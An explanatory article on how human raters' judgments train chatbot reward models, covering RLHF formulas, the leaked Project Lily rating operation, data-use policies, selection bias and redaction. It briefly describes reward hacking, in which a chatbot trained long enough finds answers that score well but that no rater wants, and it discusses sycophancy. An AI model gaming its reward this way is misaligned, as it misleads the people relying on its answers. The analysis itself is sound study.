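# What human raters see, and how it shapes the feedback that trains AI models

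## How people's ratings train a chatbot, and what a rater sees

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude go through two rounds of training. In the first, pre-training, a developer trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage fluently, but it makes a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The second round, post-training, makes the model useful, and a good part of it depends on raters, people whom developers pay to read and judge the model's answers. Raters are also known in job advertisements and news stories as annotators, labellers, contractors or prompt reviewers.

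Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, outlines the process in its policy on training data. The model writes several responses to one prompt, human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and a "reinforcement learning feedback loop" moves the model towards the kind of response that people rated well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Anthropic also trains on carefully prepared example answers and on a set of written principles.

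The "feedback loop" involves many steps. The later ones depend on the rater's choice, and the rater can judge only what is on the screen.

### From a prompt to a reward

The process starts with a prompt, which in this field means everything the model receives before it writes, including earlier turns. When a chatbot writes turn 38 of a conversation, the prompt is the previous 37 turns. Developers take prompts from real users' conversations, pay people to write them, or generate them with another model.

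Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt will usually produce a different answer the second time. The developer collects two or more answers and shows them to a rater, who picks the better one. This choice is called a preference comparison. Some developers ask for scores instead, which are easy to convert into comparisons. If a rater gives one answer a 6 and another a 4, that counts as preferring the first. Four scored answers to one prompt yield up to six comparisons, one for each pair without a tie. Comparisons also avoid a long-standing problem in surveys, where people may give different scores to answers they consider equally good. A harsh rater and a generous one may disagree on every score and still put the answers in the same order.

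No company can pay people to read every answer that a model writes during training. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would think. It is usually a language model too, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives to answer A. The standard link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, for experiments in which judges compare things two at a time:

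P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.8, the difference is 1.2. Sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that about 77 in 100 raters would choose A. Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of a rival answer.

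Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices raters made. Its error on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, if the rater picked A, the error is 0.26 and training moves the two scores a little further apart. If the rater picked B, the error is 1.46 and training pushes the scores in the other direction more than three times as strongly. Over many comparisons, the gap between the scores of two kinds of answer settles near the value that matches how often raters chose one over the other, which is zero for an even split and about 1.2 for a split of 77 to 23.

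In this basic form, the reward model's training data consist of the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice. They don't include the reason for the choice or what the rater had been able to read.

The chatbot itself changes only in the last step. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. This goes on over a great many prompts with no person reading along. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts away from the version that entered this stage:

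total reward = r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

Here p_old is the probability that the chatbot would have given this answer at the start of the stage, p_new is the probability now, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. The penalty is needed because a reward model only estimates what raters like, and a chatbot that trains against it for long enough will find answers that score well but that no rater would want. The penalty does not help when the reward model predicts the raters correctly but the raters were missing something.

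Raters also disagree with one another, and developers and researchers keep an eye on how much. The usual measure of inter-rater agreement is kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far two raters' agreement exceeds chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two people judge the same 100 pairs of answers and agree on 75, their kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5, because two people flipping coins would agree on about 50. If both raters pick the longer answer 80% of the time, they would agree on about 68 pairs by chance, and the same 75 agreements give a kappa of only 0.22. A low kappa suggests that the instructions are vague, the raters careless or the question a matter of taste. A high kappa doesn't prove the ratings are correct, because raters who all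 lack the same fact can agree perfectly on the worse answer.

### Project Lily

The most detailed public picture of this work at a large developer comes from a leak. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article about an OpenAI operation with that internal name, based on instruction guides, Slack channels, real user prompts and the rating system. Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read what real people had typed into ChatGPT, in some cases whole conversations, and to rate the chatbot's replies.

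A reviewer picks a task in a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, summarizes in writing what the user seems to be asking for, and then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated. According to one of the guides, an excellent reply should "understand the user’s intent", help accurately, and use clear, natural prose with a suitable amount of warmth. The reviewers are also meant to train the chatbot out of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and out of writing as though it were a person.

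Asking reviewers to summarize the request before they give ratings is sensible. They have to read the request to summarize it, and if the summary is wrong, anyone who checks it can see that they misread it. But the summary can only be as complete as the material on the screen, and a reviewer who doesn't know that something is missing will write a confident summary anyway.

The dashboard leaves out the user's name, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt. This summary describes what the same person has used ChatGPT for in the past, and in some cases includes roughly where they live and other personal background. A reviewer may therefore know things about a user that aren't in the conversation. In some of the prompts that Cox saw, users ask ChatGPT to keep the matter to itself. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor reading them.

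According to one guide, reviewers must also escalate tasks that raise potential safety concerns or contain personal information. This is separate from the monitoring that OpenAI has announced for users who may be planning to hurt others. The rule protects users, but it may also affect the ratings. If escalated tasks never return to the ordinary queue, the conversations with the most personal detail are the least likely to get a score.

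Nearly all of this comes from the leaked material and people who spoke to 404 Media. OpenAI's own statements cover less of it. The company told Cox that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model for detecting and removing personal information, before contractors receive them, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. OpenAI says on its help site that authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access users' content to improve model performance, unless users have opted out. It also says it may send "select portions of content" to these providers for data annotation.

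OpenAI acknowledges that outside workers read ChatGPT conversations to improve the model. On the help page, OpenAI does not mention Project Lily by name, the stages of the task, the rating system or the memory summary, and the evidence for those is the documents that 404 Media saw. "Select portions" could mean one entire conversation from a user's history, which some of the Lily tasks appear to contain, or half a dozen turns from a conversation. "Improve model performance" is just as ambiguous. Scores from 1 to 7 could be used to train a reward model in the way described above, to help staff choose between two candidate versions of ChatGPT before a release, or both.

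It is less clear how many conversations reviewers read. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The number of contractors on Project Lily isn't enough to confirm or refute that claim.

A developer also can't be sure that a human rating came from a human. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Unless somebody notices, a score that a contractor got from a chatbot goes into the data as a human rating.

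Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to 404 Media. Nieman Lab profiled Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California who finds rating work through the gig platform Outlier. Partika reads real, anonymised chat histories from products like Meta AI or ChatGPT and rates the responses against a rubric. She works mostly in 30-minute blocks, and most projects pay between $17 and $20 an hour. Reading a long conversation would take up a good part of a block before the rating began, which gives task designers a financial reason to show raters less of it.

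### What can go missing before the rater reads

In a hypothetical 40-turn conversation with a chatbot, a user mentions in turn 3 that they have chronic kidney disease. They then discuss routes, boots, trains and packing for a walking holiday. In turn 37 the user asks what to take for a sore knee, and in turn 38 the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, with a normal dose and a reminder to take it with food.

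That is ordinary advice for most adults but bad advice for this user, because ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and doctors generally tell people with kidney disease to avoid it. Suppose the developer has also generated a second answer to turn 37, which warns against ibuprofen because of the user's kidney disease and suggests paracetamol and talking to a pharmacist. A rater who has read turn 3 should prefer the second answer, but one who hasn't may well prefer the first, which is shorter and more direct, and may even mark the second down for mentioning a kidney problem for no apparent reason.

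Whether the rater reads turn 3 depends on which conversations are eligible for rating, what redaction removes from them, and how much of the remaining text the view shows.

Before any rating begins, users' settings, the type of account and the developer's contracts determine the eligible pool, the conversations that raters may open. If this user has opted out of model improvement, no rater at the company will compare the two answers for that purpose, and the reward model will get nothing from them. One missing conversation hardly matters among so many, but if the conversations that get ratings differ systematically from the ones that don't, the result is selection bias. People who talk to a chatbot about their illnesses might well be quicker than others to opt out. If they are, the reward model trains on too few conversations like this one, however careful the raters are with the rest.

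Software, or sometimes a person, redacts the remaining conversations by removing or replacing personal information before the rater reads them. Removing a surname or street address usually doesn't affect the rater's judgment, since the right advice about a sore knee doesn't depend on it. But a diagnosis can change which answer is better. If "chronic kidney disease" is removed from turn 3, a rater can read all 40 turns carefully and still lack the one fact that separates the good answer from the bad one.

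The view is everything the rater's screen shows about one item: the turns, any summary of the user's history, files, and the output of tools that the chatbot used. A view may be only an excerpt, such as turns 33 to 38, which leaves out turn 3 even though the user allowed its use and no filter altered it. A memory summary can supply context that the excerpt omits. If the summary above the prompt mentions kidney disease, a rater who sees only six turns can judge turn 38 better than one who sees all 40 with the diagnosis blanked out.

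## Which conversations raters may open

The rules about which conversations raters may open exist to protect users' privacy, but they also determine what a reward model can learn from.

### The rules in late 2026

Three of the large developers publish their conditions in some detail, in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). For a personal account, the conditions under which each company may use a conversation to improve its models are roughly these:

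| Kind of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's model improvement setting is on | Yes, while the user's "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Temporary or incognito chat | No | No | No |
| Chat in which the user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Yes, the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Yes, the whole conversation | Yes, with the last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep activity" off |
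| Chat under safety review | People may read it whatever the setting | May train safety models whatever the setting | People may read it whatever the setting |

These are mostly permissions to train, and a company can train on text that no rater reads. OpenAI is more specific about human access, giving four reasons why authorised staff and outside providers may open a conversation: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping a user with a problem, handling legal matters, and improving the models. Opting out removes only the last reason. It applies to new conversations, so earlier chats may still be used to improve the models. Parents can manage the setting for a linked teenager's account.

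Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had turned on a setting that allowed it. That year it changed the default, so that it could train on chats unless the user turned the setting off. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms of service. Anthropic writes that it uses chats "if you choose to allow us", which can also describe a setting that stays on until the user objects. An opt-in pool consists of volunteers, while an opt-out pool also includes everyone who never looked at the setting, who are probably more like the average user. The change also affected how long conversations remain available, since Anthropic keeps data for five years if the user allows training, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

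Anthropic's help pages are less clear about who reads conversations. Its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says that a small number of people involved in training have access, and that the company separates a conversation from the user's ID before any review. On another page, Anthropic says employees can't open conversations by default and lists only two exceptions, feedback and enforcement of its usage policy. The simplest way to reconcile the pages is to read the second as describing users who have turned model improvement off.

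At Google, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. The "Keep activity" setting controls both this review and the user's own history. With the setting off, new chats don't appear in the history, and Google normally deletes them after 72 hours. Some connected apps and the tasks in which Gemini operates a remote browser also stop working. A user who wants to continue last week's conversation therefore has to leave it open to review. Once a reviewer has read a chat, Google may keep its copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat from their account.

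By default, Google doesn't use audio and video from Gemini Live, its voice mode, to improve its services, but it handles transcripts according to the "Keep activity" setting. A rater may therefore read the words of a spoken conversation without hearing the speaker's tone of voice.

Meta's rules vary between products. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Facebook's privacy policy now allows Meta to use interactions with its AI to develop and improve its AI. In a notice for its Quest headsets, Meta says that trained staff review stored voice recordings and transcripts, with the pitch of the voice changed. WhatsApp users have had a much stricter option since May 2026, when Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat. Meta processes those messages in an environment that it says it cannot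 access.

Incognito Chat differs from temporary chats at OpenAI and Google because, if it works as Meta describes, Meta has nothing to show raters. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. Both companies could in principle show those chats to raters, but they promise not to.

#### Business and developer accounts

Data from organisations that pay for AI mostly stays out of training. OpenAI (2026) doesn't train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare or Teachers, or from its API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model. It does invite API customers to share their inputs and outputs, either for a whole organisation or for a single project. The commercial edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default, with exceptions for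 customers who send feedback or otherwise agree to the use of their data.

Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), human reviewers may read and annotate free-tier traffic after Google has disconnected it from the developer's account. Google doesn't use paid traffic to improve its products, but it logs prompts and answers for a limited time to catch violations and meet legal requirements. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the paid terms also apply to free use.

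Google's reviewers see API traffic only from free users outside most of Europe, who are likely to include many students, hobbyists and people trying out an idea. They don't see traffic from a hospital that uses a paid Gemini model in its appointment system, or from a hobbyist in Lyon. OpenAI's default similarly excludes ChatGPT for Healthcare, which probably gets the most medically informed questions.

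#### Thumbs and safety flags

Suppose the user with kidney disease has opted out of training but clicks thumbs-down on the ibuprofen advice. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, including the diagnosis in turn 3. Anthropic would store the entire conversation for up to five years and might also train on it, but it excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the chat. A rater could therefore see what Claude said about a document but not the document itself.

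When a user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats as context, along with uploads and data from connected apps in those chats. Specially trained teams review this material, which could include conversations unrelated to the feedback, such as questions about a divorce when the complaint was about a recipe.

People also open flagged chats for safety review, usually to decide whether somebody broke a rule or is in danger rather than to compare replies. Anthropic says it may use flagged chats to train models for its Safeguards team. So a conversation about self-harm could help train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, without helping to train the reward model on what a good reply would have been. Rules like the one in Project Lily, under which reviewers escalate sensitive tasks, can remove more of these conversations from the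 ordinary queue.

### What users know about it

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. All five providers trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read them. Only Gemini warned users about human review in the interface itself, asking them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. At two or more of the other providers, one click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrode a user's opt-out for the entire conversation.

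An earlier comparison found much the same for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025), examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Christakis's summary, all six trained on users' chats by default, some kept the data indefinitely, and opt-outs varied in how easy they were to find and how well they worked.

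Both studies compare what companies have published, so they can't establish how many chats raters open or whether staff follow the policies. The public depends on what workers disclose to learn either.

Smith (2025), writing in Fortune, reported on Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier. They said that users shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* names two projects. Omni was meant to increase engagement with the chatbots in Meta's AI Studio, and PQPE had the AI tailor its answers to a user's earlier conversations or social media profile.

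Four people's impressions are thin evidence for a comparison between companies. But one incident doesn't depend on impressions. Starting from a sexually explicit chat that the contractors had seen, a journalist found the user's real Facebook profile within minutes. For the user, this is about as bad as human review gets. For training the reward model, though, the access was useful, because raters saw the sort of conversation that stricter companies may keep from them. Much of the difficulty in choosing which conversations raters may open comes from this conflict.

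European law also requires organisations to tell people who will receive their data. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed them to a consultancy with code numbers in place of names. The court held that the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects the data, and that it depends on whether that organisation, not the recipient, can identify the people. On Constantin's reading, OpenAI therefore had to tell users about the contractors when it collected their conversations, even though it hid usernames from the contractors.

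The case concerned an EU agency, not chatbots, so applying it to raters is an argument by analogy, though a fairly natural one. How much OpenAI tells users is also debatable. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says that the company may train models on users' content and that it discloses personal data to vendors. The vendors it names include hosting companies, payment processors and customer service providers, but no companies that rate or annotate conversations. OpenAI's help page about consumer data does mention data annotation. Constantin reports that when 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company answered only after publication, by pointing to a help page.

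Clearer notice would be fairer to users, but it would probably change the sample. Some people who learn that a stranger may read their conversation will opt out, others will stay but leave out the embarrassing part, and neither group is likely to be a random selection of users.

### Selection bias

Every conversation has some probability of ending up in front of a rater. Statisticians call it the selection probability, and write it π. Outside the eligible pool, π is zero. Inside, it depends on how the developer draws the sample. If π were the same for every conversation, the rated ones would differ from the rest only by chance. Where it varies, the average over the rated conversations tends to be off by

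bias = covariance(π, y) / average of π

Here y is what the developer wants to measure, such as 1 if raters would prefer the warmer of two answers to a prompt and 0 if they would prefer the other. The covariance is positive if conversations with a high y are more likely to reach a rater, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if the two have no linear relationship. A pool can therefore leave out half of all users and still give the right average. For example, if everyone born in an even-numbered month opted out, the developer would lose a lot of data but learn nearly the same things from the rest.

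Meta explains in its Quest notice that people who speak a regional dialect and let Meta store their recordings will help its products understand that dialect better. Meta presents this as a benefit, but it follows that speakers of a dialect will get less of that help if most of them refuse storage.

#### Who opts out

More evidence exists about people's opinions on chatbot privacy than about their behavior. Christakis collects several surveys in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. A Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers found that 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a British study, 76% of users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

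These results don't clearly show who will opt out. The 45% have a motive to, but people who don't understand what happens to their chats may never look for the setting. Christakis also cites research in which users who voiced privacy concerns didn't consistently protect themselves. The people who opt out of everything may mainly be those who read settings pages, and their illnesses and debts may be much like everyone else's.

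An account setting applies to a user's conversations whatever their topic, but a user opens a temporary chat for one conversation, often because of what it is about. Google suggests temporary chats for anything a user doesn't want Gemini to remember. If people follow that advice, the conversations raters may open will include users' everyday requests, such as for recipes, but not their most sensitive questions, such as about a biopsy.

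Google's "Keep activity" setting probably selects for a different group, people with long-running projects, because they have the strongest reason to leave it on. People who ask one question and leave have little to lose by turning it off. None of these pages gives the share of users who opt out or use temporary chats, or describes what those users talk about. Without that information, it is easy to guess the direction of the bias for sensitive topics but hard to estimate its size.

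### How developers draw the sample

Even a large team of raters can read only a small part of what users write, so the developer has to choose which eligible conversations they see. The obvious choice is a uniform sample, in which every eligible conversation has the same chance of being chosen. This adds no bias, but it keeps any bias already in the eligible pool.

The developer must also decide what unit to sample. If it draws conversations at random, someone who has 500 a month has 100 times as much influence as someone who has five. If it draws individual answers, long conversations count for more than short ones. Capping the number of items per user limits the influence of the heaviest users, so the sample reflects the needs of different people more closely than the total volume of what people type.

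Developers may also filter by language, usually because they need raters who can read the conversations. The filter sets π to zero for conversations in any other language. It may also exclude a conversation that switches between Spanish and English, depending on how the software classifies it.

Developers have reason to oversample complaints, because most chatbot answers are fine and raters learn little from confirming that. Suppose users click thumbs-down in 1% of conversations and the developer fills 20% of the rating queue with those. A conversation with a complaint is then about 25 times as likely to reach a rater as one without. This helps the developer find faults but makes the queue a poor measure of how common they are. The effect is strongest for users who have opted out, because their conversations can enter the pool only if they clicked on a thumb. The developer therefore sees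 these users only when they were pleased or annoyed enough to give feedback.

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, for example by topic, and sets a quota for each. It can correct an imbalance the developer knows about, as long as software can sort the conversations before anyone reads them.

The best-documented example of such choices is from 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al.) described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Customers had typed most of the reward model's prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it could train on their data. Raters wrote the rest. The team excluded prompts from customers' finished products, which left the people using those products out of the sample.

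The team then removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took no more than 200 from any one user ID. Software classified more than 96% of the data as English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the customers weren't representative, because OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees' contacts.

They also checked whether the reward model would carry over to new raters. Reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other raters, a small drop. The team ran no equivalent check for people outside the pool. They separated training prompts from test prompts by user ID, so the test users were new to the model. But those users had come through the same waiting list to the same web page, so testing on them couldn't reveal what the page's users had in common.

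### When the wrong answer wins

A made-up example shows how much a skewed pool can change the result. A developer wants to know whether a warm or a cautious style of answer serves users better. Raters prefer the warm answer 60% of the time in everyday chats, but only 10% of the time in sensitive chats, such as those about medication or debt. Of every 100 chats, 70 are everyday and 30 are sensitive. People are much more reluctant to share the sensitive ones, so only 3 of those 30 are eligible, compared with 57 of the 70 everyday chats.

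| | All chats | Eligible chats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 70 | 57 |
| Sensitive | 30 | 3 |
| Share that is sensitive | 30% | 5% |
| Warm answer wins | 45% | 57.5% |

Across all chats, the warm answer wins 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 10% = 45% of the time, so the cautious style is better overall. In the eligible pool, the warm answer wins 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 57.5% of the time, which reverses the ranking even though every rater saw the whole conversation and judged it well. More ratings from this pool would make the 57.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

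#### Reweighting

The standard correction is to weight each rating by its group's share of all chats divided by its share of rated chats. The weight is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, for everyday chats and 0.30 / 0.05, or 6, for sensitive chats. With these weights, the average returns to 45%.

The repair costs precision, because a few ratings now carry much of the result. Among 1,000 ratings from this pool, about 950 concern everyday chats and 50 concern sensitive ones. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a common rule for the loss:

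effective number of ratings = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For this sample, Kish's rule gives about 430, which means the developer has paid for 1,000 ratings and has roughly the information of 430. The rule takes into account only the weights, not how the ratings came out. Raters nearly agree about the sensitive chats here, so for this particular percentage the weighted sample is about as precise as 870 ratings from a random draw. But the result is also more fragile. If raters misjudge five of the 50 sensitive comparisons in the same direction, the overall figure moves by three percentage points, whereas five such mistakes among the everyday comparisons would move it by less than half a point.

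A developer with a large pool can avoid most of this by stratifying the sample before rating begins. A pool of a million eligible chats would contain 50,000 sensitive ones, more than enough to fill 300 of every 1,000 places in the sample. The objection is that raters would read six times as many conversations about medication and debt as before, all from the minority of users who hadn't kept such conversations back.

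Either method requires the developer to know that 30% of all chats are sensitive, and that figure includes chats that raters aren't allowed to open. Software could estimate it without anyone reading the chats. Google says that users' Gemini settings don't control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, which seems to allow counting topics this way.

A harder problem to fix is that both methods treat the three eligible sensitive chats as typical of the other 27. People who leave model improvement on while they discuss a diagnosis may be less worried than those who turn it off, or have a milder diagnosis, and may want a different kind of answer. If raters would prefer the warm answer in 30% of the 27 hidden chats, its true win rate across all chats is just over 50%. Reweighting would still give 45%, which makes the wrong answer the winner, and nothing in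 the rated chats would reveal the mistake.

If no sensitive chat is eligible, weighting can't correct the pool, because the formula would divide 0.30 by zero. The pool then supports no estimate of what users in sensitive chats prefer. Meta's Incognito Chat would have this effect if people used it for most of their sensitive questions. The main proposal in Christakis's study, a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, would have the same effect. In that mode, the provider wouldn't train on conversations and would keep human review to a minimum. The privacy case for it is strong, since people have the most to lose in these conversations. But a developer that adopted it would need a source other than its users' chats to learn what a good answer about medication looks like.

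#### What the reward model does with the gap

A reward model reads the prompt along with the answer, so if it can distinguish sensitive chats from everyday ones, it can learn a separate preference for each instead of one average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate for the warm answer corresponds to scoring it about 0.4 points above the cautious one, and a 10% win rate to scoring it about 2.2 points below. The mix of chats in the pool affects how many comparisons the model has for learning each preference, but doesn't change these score differences.

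Sensitive chats vary, so 50 comparisons are probably too few. They might include six about medication, four about debt and one about a dying parent, and the reward model has to extrapolate from these to the cases in between. Its errors are therefore concentrated in these rare chats. Training the chatbot makes this worse, because it also reinforces answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

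A reward model that can't tell sensitive chats from the others will follow the overall average. At a win rate of 57.5%, it scores the warm answer about 0.3 points higher in every chat, which rewards the chatbot for being warm even to someone who needed to hear that they shouldn't take the pills. The usual test, which uses fresh comparisons from the eligible pool, might not catch this. In that test, a reward model that always scores the warm answer higher agrees with raters 57.5% of the time, and the best possible model, which scores the cautious answer higher in sensitive chats, agrees 61.5% of the time. The four-point gap is easy to attribute to raters' differing tastes. Across all chats, the same two models would agree with raters 45% and 69% of the time.

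## How redaction changes what is judged

Redaction can reverse a rating when it hides a diagnosis, though hiding a surname rarely has any effect. How often redaction reverses ratings depends on what the redactor looks for and what it puts in place of the removed text.

### Inside a redactor

OpenAI screens ChatGPT conversations with a version of Privacy Filter, which it released in April 2026. OpenAI's model card (2026), a technical description published with the model, covers how the released version works and where it fails.

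Privacy Filter marks the personal passages in a text for other software to remove, and writes no text itself. A chatbot that redacts a document has to write the whole document out again, and may change far more than the names. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* includes an extreme case, in which a small language model from Google redacted medical records. On BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts that runs from 0 to 1, its versions scored 0.07 against the originals, while records that clinicians had redacted by hand scored 0.93. If redaction changed a conversation that much, raters would be judging a different conversation from the one that took place.

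Privacy Filter first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a label. The labels cover eight categories: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates that identify somebody, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which show whether a token begins, continues, ends or forms the whole of a passage. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 33. In "I'm Priya Shah, born 9 May 1951", the filter labels "Priya" as the beginning of a name, "Shah" as its end, and the tokens in "9 May 1951" as the beginning, middle and end of a date.

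Privacy Filter labels each token using the 128 tokens on either side, a window of 257 including the token itself. It repeats this in eight layers, and each layer can carry information another 128 tokens, so a clue could in principle affect a label about 1,000 tokens away. In practice, a clue's influence fades with distance. OpenAI tested conversations in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Privacy Filter missed more of these numbers as the distance increased.

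Labels chosen one at a time can contradict each other, for example by ending a date that never began. A decoder therefore compares whole sequences of labels, rules out the impossible ones and picks the sequence with the highest total:

total = sum of token scores + sum of transition scores

The filter's operator can adjust the transition scores, which apply to steps from one label to the next, such as the step from ordinary text into a name. Suppose "September" scores 2.0 as ordinary text and 1.7 as the start of a private date. Other things being equal, the filter leaves it visible. If the operator adds 0.5 to the score for starting a date, the filter masks it, along with many other borderline dates. This raises recall, the share of personal details that the filter catches, and tends to lower precision, the share of masked text that really was personal. A privacy team has good reason to favour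 recall, since nobody can take back a leaked address, but doing so hides more harmless text from raters.

Finally, software replaces each marked passage with a placeholder that names its category. The sentence becomes "I'm [PERSON], born [DATE]", so a rater can no longer tell that Priya is 75.

The released filter has no category for illnesses, medicines, jobs or ages, so it should leave the diagnosis in turn 3 of the chronic kidney disease example unredacted. OpenAI says it designed the filter to focus on identifiers and often preserve other context, which is sensible for ratings. But OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own work, and fine-tuning can change the categories.

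A stricter policy removes far more text. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) used 555 European court cases in which experts had marked everything that could identify a person. The cases contained 1,612 direct identifiers, such as names and passport numbers (about three per case), and 19,197 indirect ones, such as ages, nationalities and professions (about 35 per case). The indirect identifiers are also more likely to affect what counts as good advice.

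### How often it goes wrong

Privacy Filter reached 98% recall and 94% precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic text with labelled personal details. It did much worse on a dataset of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, with 80% recall and 41% precision. Precision was low partly because that dataset counts only details about the person asking, so masking a doctor's name is an error. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, recall and precision both rose to 96%. This suggests that a developer can adapt the filter to its own users' conversations, but somebody has to label examples first.

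*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 redactors on 200 documents, most based on real ones. A redactor scores higher for covering details that are always sensitive, and lower for masking harmless text or cutting a passage in the wrong place. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and no other small model of its type scored higher. The largest commercial models averaged 0.71.

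The team also asked 85 people to redact some of the documents. The participants agreed with the benchmark on 89.4% of the details it always requires a redactor to remove, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. A diagnosis in a chat about knee pain could belong to the second group. So even with a more accurate redactor, a developer would still have to decide what raters should see.

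OpenAI's own stress tests show how much the filter depends on wording. Sometimes a clue such as "my home landline number is" came just before the personal detail, sometimes just after, and sometimes there was none. The filter caught these shares of the details:

| Detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
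| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

In chat, people often leave out the clue because the previous message makes it obvious. Language also affects how well the filter works. When the clue came first, it caught 96% of details in English but only 72% in Turkish.

The filter also masks things it shouldn't. When OpenAI spelled out personal details in the phonetic alphabet, only 27% of what the filter masked was personal, because words like "charlie" and "oscar" look like names. In the model card, OpenAI warns of mistakes with public figures, places and common nouns, and adds that in medical, legal and financial work, among other fields, excess redaction can "remove material context needed for review". People ask chatbots about these subjects too, so redaction could also remove context that raters need.

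### Deletion, placeholders and substitutes

A developer who finds a personal detail can delete it, replace it with a placeholder, or replace it with a realistic substitute. Each method misleads raters differently.

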